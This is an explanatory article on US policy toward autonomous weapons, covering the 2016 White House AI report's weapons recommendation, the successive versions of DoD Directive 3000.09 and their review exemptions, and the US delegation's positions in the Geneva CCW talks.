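# The 2016 White House AI report on autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law

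## What the 2016 report said about AI in weapons

The Obama White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on October 12, 2016. The report surveys policy on artificial intelligence (AI), from self-driving cars to school curricula, and makes 23 recommendations. Fewer than two of its pages deal with weapons. The last recommendation is that the government finish writing a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, consistent with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. In US policy, an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

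The executive branch coordinates science policy across departments through the National Science and Technology Council. The council's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, formed in May 2016, developed the report, and its Committee on Technology reviewed it and concurred. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alongside a co-chair from the Department of Commerce. John Holdren, who directed that office and advised the president on science, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the cover letter. The report therefore came from a civilian science office, but the Department of Defense (DoD), the State Department, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council all had seats on the subcommittee, and nothing suggests that the weapons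 pages surprised the DoD.

### The law behind the weapons pages

The report relies on two rules of IHL, which it defines in footnotes, and on one procedure. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

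Suppose a mortar crew is firing from the roof of an apartment block with forty residents inside. The rule of distinction allows an attack on the crew but forbids one aimed at the residents. It does not settle whether the attacker may drop a large bomb on the roof, which would hit a lawful target but also bring down the building. Under the rule of proportionality, the commander must weigh forty likely deaths against the value of silencing one mortar, and the bomb is very hard to justify. A small guided munition that kills the crew and breaks some windows is much easier to justify. If the residents flee, the large bomb may become lawful too, even within the hour.

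A weapons review happens much earlier, before a state adopts a new weapon. The state's lawyers examine whether its forces could use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews. The United States never ratified that protocol but reviews its weapons under its own military rules. The lawyers can assess whether a weapon is accurate enough to aim at a mortar crew, but they cannot know about the apartment block.

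That gap matters more for a weapon that picks its own targets. In the same month as the White House report, Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, doubted that software could replicate either judgment in the foreseeable future. He pointed out that combatants often look like civilians, and that weighing civilian risk against military gain is hard even for the most experienced commanders. Sauer argued for a ban, while the White House report started from the same two rules but did not call for one.

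### "AI in Weapon Systems"

The report's section on weapons begins by saying that the United States has incorporated autonomy into certain weapons for decades. It names none of them and only cites a 2015 Army War College survey in a footnote. A standard example is the Phalanx gun on Navy ships, which can engage incoming missiles without a human pushing the button. Sauer classes Phalanx as automatic rather than autonomous because it repeats preprogrammed actions within tight limits and fires at objects, though he admits that the line is artificial and skips over a gray area. If Phalanx counts as autonomous, then autonomous weapons are old and familiar, and the next ones need more of the same care, but if it doesn't, those decades are poor evidence about a machine that looks for people in a town.

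The report also makes a humanitarian case for autonomy, which it says may allow greater precision and "safer, more humane military operations". It gives two examples. Precision-guided munitions get a job done with fewer weapons and less collateral damage, and remotely piloted vehicles keep military personnel further from danger. These benefits are real, but they come from guidance and distance, not from weapons choosing their own targets. An operator flies the drone, as the report itself states a few paragraphs later, and a guided bomb typically goes where someone sent it. The report leaves out a more direct argument, reported by Sauer, that was available in 2016. Machines feel no fear or stress and have no instinct for self-preservation, so they could hold their fire longer than a frightened soldier would. The executive summary also changes the body's "may allow" to "allowing", which makes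 a possibility read like an established result.

The report acknowledges risk in one sentence, which says that moving away from direct human control "involves some risks and can raise legal and ethical questions". It does not specify which ones. Sauer's list from the same month included weapons killing their own side faster than anyone could intervene, two adversaries' systems setting off an escalation that nobody had tested or foreseen, the problem of who is responsible for unlawful deaths, and the objection that letting an algorithm decide to kill violates human dignity whatever the outcome.

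The 2016 report says the key is to "continue ensuring" that forces use all weapons, including autonomous ones, consistently with IHL. The word "continue" implies that they already do. The report also treats legality as a question of how people use a weapon rather than what kind of weapon it is. This is the core of the American position and the reason the report never raises a ban. The report adds that the government should keep taking steps against proliferation and keep developing standards with partners and allies, but it does not describe the steps or the standards. Proliferation deserved more than half a sentence if Sauer was right that autonomy is mainly software running on hardware that civilians can buy.

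Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through five protocols, had been holding informal talks in Geneva on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" since 2014. The National Science and Technology Council reports that states had no common understanding of the term. It objects to counting remotely piloted drones as such systems, and it dismisses "meaningful human control", the standard that many states and campaigners favored, as undefined. The US priority had been to repeat that every weapon must comply with IHL, and therefore to stress the importance of weapons reviews. A CCW conference in December 2016 was to decide whether the talks would continue.

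In the United States, DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", issued in November 2012, governed these weapons. According to the report, the directive requires senior defense officials to approve any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself with lethal force, both before formal development and again before fielding, and "neither prohibits nor encourages" such weapons. It also requires rigorous testing and trained personnel. The report mentions, without detail, that the government was also conducting a comprehensive review of autonomy in defense systems.

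The next paragraph, which few people seem to remember, lists nonlethal uses of AI, including logistics, maintenance, veterans' healthcare, evacuating casualties, cyber-defense and intelligence analysis. It suggests that these "may turn out to be the most important for DoD". Some of them are more closely connected to weapons than the list implies. Armed forces find many of their targets through intelligence analysis, so an error there can lead to deaths even when a person fires the weapon, a risk the report does not discuss.

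The report ends its discussion of these weapons by observing that their future is hard to predict, that change is rapid, and that agencies were in "active, ongoing" discussions about a government-wide policy.

### The wording of Recommendation 23

Recommendation 23 is that the US government should "complete the development of a single, government-wide policy" on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, "consistent with international humanitarian law".

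"Complete" means that work on the policy had begun, and the executive summary confirms that agencies across the government were already developing it. The request was smaller than it sounds, because the White House was asking its own administration to finish that work.

The directive binds only the Department of Defense. On the plainest reading, a "single", "government-wide" policy would also have covered the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice, which were all on the subcommittee, and would have replaced any policies that individual departments already had.

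The closing paragraph of the report's body text refers only to a policy on autonomous weapons, but the recommendation also covers semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects. The recommended policy would therefore have applied to homing missiles and many other weapons already in service, as well as to future ones.

The reference to IHL is the least demanding part of the recommendation, since IHL binds the United States whether or not a policy mentions it. It is also narrower than the body text, which calls for a policy consistent with "shared human values, national security interests, and international and domestic obligations". The recommendation leaves out the values, the interests, the domestic obligations and some of the international ones. IHL applies only in armed conflict, while police and border agencies mostly use force outside it, under human rights law, which generally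 sets a stricter limit on killing. A policy could therefore be government-wide and consistent with IHL and still leave open what a federal law enforcement agency may do with an armed robot. This may only be loose drafting, but the White House had received a warning on exactly this point a few months earlier, in one of the comments cited in the report's footnote.

The weapons pages also omit "appropriate levels of human judgment", the United States' own standard for the human role in the use of force, set out in the directive. The omission is odd because the report faults "meaningful human control" for lacking a definition, and the American phrase had the same problem. Sauer noted that the directive left open what counts as appropriate. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed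 the human judgment requirement. The White House report proposes neither a ban nor a new treaty. It names no agency to lead the work and sets no deadline, when the administration had a hundred days left in office.

### Public comments and press reaction

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the public until July 22 to comment in no more than 2,000 words. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses on September 6 in *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The collected file, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes both essays from Google and other companies and a citizen's question about whether anyone in government had seen *Terminator*. Footnote 79 of the White House report cites two of the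 comments, from Human Rights Watch and from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as examples of people raising concerns about lethal autonomous weapons.

Mary Wareham wrote for Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She asked the White House to support a preemptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, which she said did not yet exist. On distinction, she argued that deciding whether a person is a lawful target often depends on cues such as tone of voice and body language, which humans read because they can identify with other humans. On proportionality, she thought it highly unlikely that anyone could program a robot in advance for every situation it might face, so it would have to interpret events as they happened. She added that once armies have such weapons, police forces could use them for crowd control, where human rights law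 applies.

Her forecasts about perception are the weaker part of the case, because sensors and software improve, and a ban based on what machines cannot do becomes harder to defend as they do. Her argument about accountability does not depend on those technical limits. A court cannot punish a robot, and criminal liability would probably reach a commander only if he meant to use the weapon to break the law. In the United States, the immunity of the military and its contractors would also impede civil suits. This concern was not limited to campaigners. Erin Hahn and two colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US military, also asked who answers for accidental deaths that an autonomous system causes in war. They noted that lawyers were then assessing military AI under existing IHL, and warned that more advanced systems might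 behave in ways their makers had not foreseen and so strain that framework. The White House pages do not discuss accountability.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wanted the United States to back international agreements that keep humans in the loop. Anthony Aguirre, who submitted its comment, feared an arms race that would end in cheap weapons of mass destruction that many groups could get. He thought an agreement could slow the race even if it was enforced less strongly than nuclear arms agreements.

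The footnote doesn't describe what DeepMind wrote, but the views of the company's leaders are on record elsewhere. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, had signed a July 2015 open letter, which Wareham cited, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. According to Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018), the company's founders later joined more than 2,400 people in pledging not to work on lethal AI. Human Rights Watch also held its position, and its *Making the Case* (December 2016) set out the argument for a ban at greater length. The body of the White House report says that "technical experts, ethicists, and others" had raised issues, but doesn't mention that some of them had asked for a prohibition.

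Reporters disagreed about what the weapons recommendation meant. Mlot's *White House* (2016), a PCMag story that Fox News carried, ran under a headline that readers need not worry about killer robots, a reassurance the drafters never gave. The Sociable's *White House report blends ethical AI practice with military applications* (2016) accused the White House of calling for enhanced weapons, which Recommendation 23 does not do. It more usefully asked how something built to kill can be made "safer". It relied on the executive summary's version of the humanitarian claim, which omits the "may".

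The most useful coverage came from FedScoop, a trade outlet for government technology. *White House unveils new goals for AI* mentioned the weapons policy in its first sentence. It also reported remarks that Denis McDonough, Obama's chief of staff, had made that summer and that do not appear in Recommendation 23. McDonough wanted "an appropriate human interaction" in any weapon that used AI. He also said that arms control negotiations might be needed to take some capabilities "off the table", and that the administration was designing its policy to lead the world toward a code of conduct.

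## How the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons works

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on November 21, 2012, and his original text was still in force when the White House report came out. Its fifteen pages mostly set out which officials must check what. The directive is meant to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that could cause an "unintended engagement". It does not discuss whether a machine should ever decide to kill. An unintended engagement is a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive lists coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy hacking among the possible causes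 of failure.

### Definitions and the human role

The directive classifies weapons by the human's role rather than the machine's sophistication. A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the targets, either individually or as "specific target groups." The weapon may still perform tasks such as finding and tracking potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot, and steering itself in the last seconds of flight.

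The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, unexploded ordnance or mines. Like autonomous weapons, mines can hit victims whom no operator chose, but they have their own rules.

The directive requires that the people who command and operate any weapon it covers be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), defends leaving "appropriate" undefined because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. That is reasonable, since firing a gun at missiles over open sea requires less deliberation than firing one that covers a street. But leaving the term undefined also means that nobody outside the Pentagon can tell in advance what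 would fail the test. The *Defense Primer* adds that judgment can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not mean manual control. People may make all of those decisions before launch.

### The approval procedure in 2012

A program office first has to work out whether its weapon needs senior review, the extra approval by top officials. The 2012 text exempts three uses:

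- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. If one sits on a drone, it must not start choosing new targets when the communications link fails.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they provide local defense for a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, or for an installation with people in it, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may not select humans as targets.
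- Autonomous weapons are exempt when they use only nonlethal, nonkinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

An exempt weapon still goes through ordinary procurement, and it still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review.

Three officials must approve any other use before formal development and again before fielding: the under secretary of defense for policy; the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

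Before development, reviewers mostly judge the weapon's design. The design must leave room for appropriate human judgment and guard against failure, tampering and hacking. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time the commander intended, or else break off or seek more human input. The program must have realistic test plans that allow for what an enemy might do, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary legal review in coordination with the department's general counsel.

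Before the weapon is fielded, the program must go beyond plans and demonstrate that commanders and operators can exercise judgment with it and use it lawfully. The program must also have tested the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions. Operators need training in what the weapon can and can't do, and an interface they can readily understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. A full legal review must also be complete before fielding. The military services must ensure that such reviews check the weapon against all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

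The testing rules apply whether or not a weapon needs senior review. Testers look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behavior that nobody designed and that appears only when the system operates in a complex environment. If engineers change the system after its initial operational tests, testers must recheck the software to confirm that the critical safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service notes that changes caused by machine learning would also require new tests. On a strict reading, a weapon that kept learning in the field would need repeated retesting.

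Field commanders need the three officials' approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. In cases of "urgent military operational need", those officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements of senior review, but the deputy secretary can't waive the legal review.

### Three weapons under the 2012 text

A destroyer has a close-in gun in automatic mode, with an officer watching. Six missiles come over the horizon, and the gun chooses which to shoot first and fires without anyone approving each burst. Sauer would call this gun automatic, but under the directive it is an autonomous weapon. It is still exempt from senior review because the officer can stop it, the ship has a crew, the targets are missiles and the attack leaves no time for any other response. The same gun on a ship with no crew would need senior review under the 2012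 text. A speedboat full of attackers is a harder case, since the text does not make clear whether a gun that selects a crewed boat is "selecting humans as targets".

The directive classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the target, such as an enemy frigate found on radar, and the missile switches on its own seeker near the end of the flight. Such a missile needs no review by the three senior officials, but crews must use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. The seeker may be unable to tell the frigate from another large ship, so hitting the right one depends on good timing and aim. If a ferry crosses at the wrong moment, the missile may engage it instead. The classification also depends on how crews use the missile, because if they fired it along a bearing with no known target, hoping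 it would find one, the missile would be selecting the target.

In the third, hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone with a warhead to circle a ten-kilometer square for two hours and attack any armored vehicle its software recognizes. No operator has picked a particular vehicle, and the area may not contain one. This is an autonomous weapon that uses lethal force to attack, so no exemption applies and it needs senior review twice. A video feed and an abort button would make it human-supervised, but it would still need review because it wouldn't be defending anything. If the operator had to approve each vehicle as a target, the drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt. Anduril, an American defense company, has reportedly run its Altius drones that way. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the drone can carry out a whole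 mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on a target.

The 2012 text might have allowed the loitering drone to avoid review, because it did not define "specific target groups". A program office could have argued that "the armored vehicles in this square" were a group, that the commander had selected it, and that the drone was therefore semi-autonomous. This is a bad argument, but the glossary did not rule it out.

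### The White House summary against the text

The White House report says that senior officials must approve any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself with lethal force. The directive does not require that approval for the destroyer's gun, because it exempts supervised local defense. The report omits both this exemption and the directive's waiver. The exemption covers the best-known autonomous weapons in American service. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defenses often have a fully automated mode for use against massed attacks, according to the defense news site Breaking Defense. Even if shooting down a missile does not count as lethal force, these systems also defend against aircraft, and Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003.

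The other two exemptions are consistent with the report's summary, because semi-autonomous weapons do not select their own targets and jamming equipment is not lethal. But the summary is too narrow in one respect. The directive exempts nonlethal autonomous weapons from senior review only if they use nonkinetic force against equipment, so one that fired rubber bullets at a crowd would still need review.

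The report was right on the larger point that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike. The destroyer's gun needs no such approval, and the loitering drone wouldn't either once it had passed both reviews. Pentagon officials have not always been clear about this. In June 2026 one of them told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". As the term is usually used, only semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", and neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive limits the armed forces to those weapons.

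### The 2017 amendment and the 2023 reissue

The Department of Defense amended the directive on May 8, 2017, making changes that it described as administrative and that do not affect the three weapons. Most of the changes updated titles and references, but one deleted a clause under which the directive would have expired in November 2022 unless the department reissued it or certified it as current.

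Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of the directive on January 25, 2023. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change". That is true of the basic design, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) changes many details, some of them important.

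Because the acquisition post had been split in two, the under secretary for research and engineering now joins the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins the one before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaces the chairman. A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff, prepares the reviews and advises the services on whether a weapon needs one, but has no approval authority. The new text also includes a flow chart. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that the old text hadn't made clear whom to talk to or how to start a review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new clarity was meant to signal to program managers that they could go ahead.

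Some of the new checks are stricter. A weapon must now operate within the intended area as well as the intended time. Its design and planned use must account for risks to non-targets, and any AI in it must comply with the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. A program must show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Approved weapons need a new review if their algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially.

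Some exemptions became narrower and others broader. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. The homing missile therefore stays exempt, but a version that could also be set to search for targets on its own would not be. The glossary also defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a general class or type of target. This closes most of the loophole in the review requirement for the loitering drone. Just Security describes a brigade sending a drone swarm against a tank formation twenty minutes after a scout saw it. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may search for them individually.

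The destroyer's gun is exempt under both versions of the directive, but the exemption now also covers networked defense, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the ship or base it protects. The exemption applies only to weapons designed to let operators intervene, and the directive has no specific rule for a lost link. Breaking Defense took the broader exemption to mean that the weapon could keep firing after the network failed and its distant supervisor could no longer see anything, but the text is less clear than that.

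A new exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels against "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. The gun would now be exempt on a ship with no crew. The exemption does not require the defense to be local or the attack to be time-critical. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. Breaking Defense's reporter added that enemy tanks are equipment but tend to have people in them. A supervised version of the loitering drone might therefore escape review if its owners described it as an escort for robot trucks. A review board should reject that description, but it would not review a weapon already treated as exempt.

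The waiver terms also became looser. A single approving official can now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 text named all three together, and the clause no longer exempts the legal review from being waived. Another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, so lawyers should still examine any weapon that receives a waiver. However, a waiver could release the senior officials from their duty to verify that the review took place.

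### Objections to the 2023 text

Human Rights Watch reviewed the new version with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Their basic complaint is that the directive does not prohibit any weapons, even autonomous ones that target people, and that officials can waive the review such weapons would need. The Pentagon would not dispute this description, and Horowitz himself said that the directive bans no particular weapon.

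Several of their other objections concern single words, and an unnamed Pentagon official answered some of them at a briefing in January 2023. The directive used to define an unintended engagement as a use of force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, and now defines it as a use of force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the change excluded indirect harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure that later hurts civilians. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the term to anything the weapon targeted by mistake. The new definition does now cover a missile that locks onto an airliner and misses. It also loses some indirect harm, but less than Human Rights Watch suggests, because it still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

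The department had also deleted several references to "control", a word that American diplomats disliked. The official said this was for "technical accuracy" and avoided questions about how control differs from judgment. The main phrase deleted concerned losing control of a weapon to outsiders, but the new text still requires protection against interference by "unauthorized parties". Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons also still requires the operator to retain "control" over the choice of targets. The official said "shall" was changed to "will" because of the Pentagon's style guide, which does forbid "shall".

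Two other complaints from Human Rights Watch are stronger. The first is that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, and now it has to provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, because no test can ensure this, but the directive sets no figure for sufficient confidence, so someone must decide how much is enough. The second is that the directive still did not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" or say who decides what is appropriate. This was still true in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had drafted a law that would make the phrase more specific, including requirements for operators to have means to intervene and for records of how a weapon selected its targets.

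Some people who want the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster have a different criticism. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should cover not just drones and missiles but also the software that gathers sensor data and assigns targets to many weapons at once. The current definition arguably covers such software already, since it is based on whether a system selects and engages targets, but CSIS says that in practice people read it as a rule about munitions. If they do, a program could have a command system choose a target for each drone, then treat every drone as semi-autonomous, as if a person had selected its target.

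### What is known of actual reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed senior review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or those that had were given waivers. Another explanation is that a weapon can spend years in trials before it needs senior approval. Horowitz pointed out in 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, and the most advanced programs, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experiments.

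After reissuing the directive in 2023, the Pentagon would not give details of its autonomous weapon reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that a senior official said in August 2023 that "we have started that process" and that the details were classified. A month later, a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

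Congress has since added reporting requirements. The defense act for fiscal year 2025, whose text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires yearly reports covering lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, those that received waivers, those under review, and those that failed to win approval. DefenseScoop (2024) noted that each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Under the following year's act, also in AGORA, the secretary of defense must tell the defense committees about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason for it.

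The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. Just Security knew of no reports that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, and of no direct Pentagon statement that they had not.

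## The US position in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

By the time the White House report came out, American diplomats in Geneva had spent more than two years describing the Pentagon's directive to other governments. They wanted the talks to continue without an early decision on what should come of them. The report summarizes their position in a few sentences. The reasoning is in the delegation's own statements, most of them delivered by Michael Meier, a State Department lawyer.

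### How the convention makes decisions

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980. Each of its protocols sets rules for one category of weapon, as Løvold explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). A protocol binds only the states that join it. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers, which no army had yet used in war, and campaigners wanted a similar protocol for autonomous weapons.

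The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. This rule helps explain why the major military powers attend. Other governments, frustrated with the rule, wrote treaties against antipersonnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

In 2013 the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met on these terms in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. The meetings could report to the parties but not make decisions.

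### What the delegation said from 2014 to 2016

In November 2014, Meier (2014), in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, called it "premature" to decide where the talks should lead, and asked for at least five more days of talks the next year. He used the same word the following April. At the third meeting he again wanted states to improve their understanding rather than settle on outcomes. This was reasonable in the first year of talks, when nobody had defined the weapons. But by the third meeting nobody had said how much understanding would be enough, so a government that didn't want a treaty could rely on this argument alone for as long as that question stayed open. None of these statements rejects a new ban outright. The delegation did so in a briefing paper of November 2017, which the U.S. Delegation's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons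 Systems (LAWS)* (2020) lists under the title "Why the U.S. Delegation Does Not Support a Ban on LAWS".

Meier also insisted that the talks concerned only future weapons. In April 2015, *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (Meier, 2015) excluded remotely piloted aircraft and "other existing weapons systems". A year later, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016) also excluded homing munitions such as torpedoes, systems that operate in cyberspace, and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis.

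Drones and most homing munitions are easy to exclude from the category of lethal autonomous weapons because people pick their targets, but Patriot and Aegis are harder because they have automatic modes. The U.S. Delegation (2015) told the April 2015 meeting that American policy permitted "human-supervised lethal autonomous weapons" to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. But a year later, Meier said that defensive systems of this kind were not "lethal autonomous weapons".

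A government has an obvious reason to keep its air defenses out of a possible treaty, but excluding them also removed most of the evidence about autonomy in weapons. By contrast, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, deliberately included some weapons already in service in its 2016 working definition, because their use could help states see what made autonomy acceptable in some cases and worrying in others. The U.S. Delegation did cite existing weapons when their record helped its case, arguing that newer weapons had become more precise and that LAWS "may continue this trend".

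Meier thought the talks did not yet need a definition of LAWS, only a clearer idea of their scope. He said some delegates were talking about machines that could teach themselves, and others about rudimentary computerized weapons. There was a case for waiting, since a definition largely determines what a treaty would cover and states would have argued over its wording.

He also presented Directive 3000.09 at both April meetings, stressing each time that it neither encouraged nor prohibited LAWS and so did not establish a US position on whether anyone should build them. In 2016 he invited other states to share their own policies. Few governments had published anything comparable, so the directive gave the United States a policy to present and a reason to discuss procedure rather than prohibition.

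The delegation said more than the White House report about whether LAWS would be good or bad for the world. It acknowledged the fear that governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk, but replied that the lower risk might also make them more willing to send peacekeepers or stop atrocities. Both could be true, and the delegation's argument does not indicate which would happen more often.

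### Human judgment or human control

The dispute over the human role was between two phrases, "meaningful human control" and the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2015 Meier mentioned the American phrase only when describing the directive, but in 2016 he offered it to the meeting as an alternative to "meaningful human control".

He gave two reasons. First, many delegations and experts had found the term "meaningful human control" subjective and therefore hard to understand, a concern the United States shared. Second, he argued that the relationship between people and a weapon extends throughout its development and use and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target".

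His point about the whole life of a weapon is correct, but the other side had already accepted it. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. Its paper for the April 2016 meeting said the phrase required four things: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the weapon, the intended outcome and the surroundings; timely human judgment and action, with the potential to intervene; and accountability. Much of this happens long before an attack. The group preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" partly because it wanted a general principle, and what is appropriate depends on context.

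The ICRC also accepted that people exercise control while they develop a weapon and when they activate it, and asked whether this could make up for having little or no control once the weapon was operating. Human Rights Watch defended the word "control" in an April 2016 memorandum to delegates. It thought "control" was stronger than "judgment" and broad enough to include it, and pointed out that control was already a familiar idea in international law, including the law on mines and biological weapons.

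A commander might send a drone to circle a ten-kilometer square and look for armored vehicles. Before launch, the commander studies the area, confirms that civilians have left and picks a quiet hour. Forty minutes later, farmers come back for their tractors, and the software mistakes the tractors for armored vehicles. The commander has used judgment, and perhaps an appropriate level of it. Whether there was control depends on other things, such as whether anyone could call the drone off or whether the commander had set it to return after ten minutes. A reviewer could interpret the American phrase as requiring those safeguards, and some of them appear elsewhere in the directive, but the word "judgment" doesn't require them.

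Meier's complaint about subjectivity applies equally to the American phrase. That phrase is usable inside one department because the senior review backs it, but Geneva had no official whom the parties would all trust to decide what was appropriate. Article 36 had tried to explain publicly what its own phrase meant, though its list also left difficult questions of degree open, such as how predictable a weapon must be.

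Diplomats later tried to combine the two phrases. The draft under discussion in March 2026 used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

### Whether existing law is enough

The delegation made its fullest legal argument on April 16, 2015. It said that no provision of IHL specifically prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons, and that a weapon is generally lawful unless some rule forbids it. An American legal review would reject a weapon that was intended to cause superfluous injury, was inherently indiscriminate, or belonged to a class that a treaty had banned. An autonomous weapon need not fall into any of these categories, but the lawyers reviewing it could still find that it needed restrictions on its use, special training or its own rules of engagement.

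Some participants thought the Martens Clause already banned LAWS. The clause, which dates from 1899, invokes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that no treaty covers. The U.S. Delegation called the clause relevant to autonomy but denied that it prohibits any particular weapon. It read the clause as recognizing that customary IHL still governs conduct when no specific rule applies.

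The delegation added that states disagreed too much about what LAWS were for anyone to say that customary law prohibited them. This is in tension with Meier's view, a year later, that the talks could do without a definition. Without a definition, states could not answer whether customary law prohibited LAWS, and the American approach treats a weapon as lawful unless a clear rule prohibits it.

The delegation also asked states to separate what is illegal from what is "morally undesirable", warning that they would otherwise end up in "a morass of hypotheticals". This is good advice for interpreting existing law, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to make new law, since states often prohibit a weapon because they find it undesirable and existing rules do not clearly forbid it. The delegation listed the moral objections fairly, including the worry that a machine would lack the mercy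 that sometimes restrains a soldier where the law does not. But it then described these objections as "some of the technical challenges" of developing LAWS, a description that poorly fits the worry about mercy.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first published in June 2015, states that the rules of distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons. Because a weapon is an object and cannot have obligations, the law does not require it to determine for itself whether its target is a military objective. The people using the weapon must comply with the rules, and their duty to take precautions may be greater when its autonomous functions are more sophisticated.

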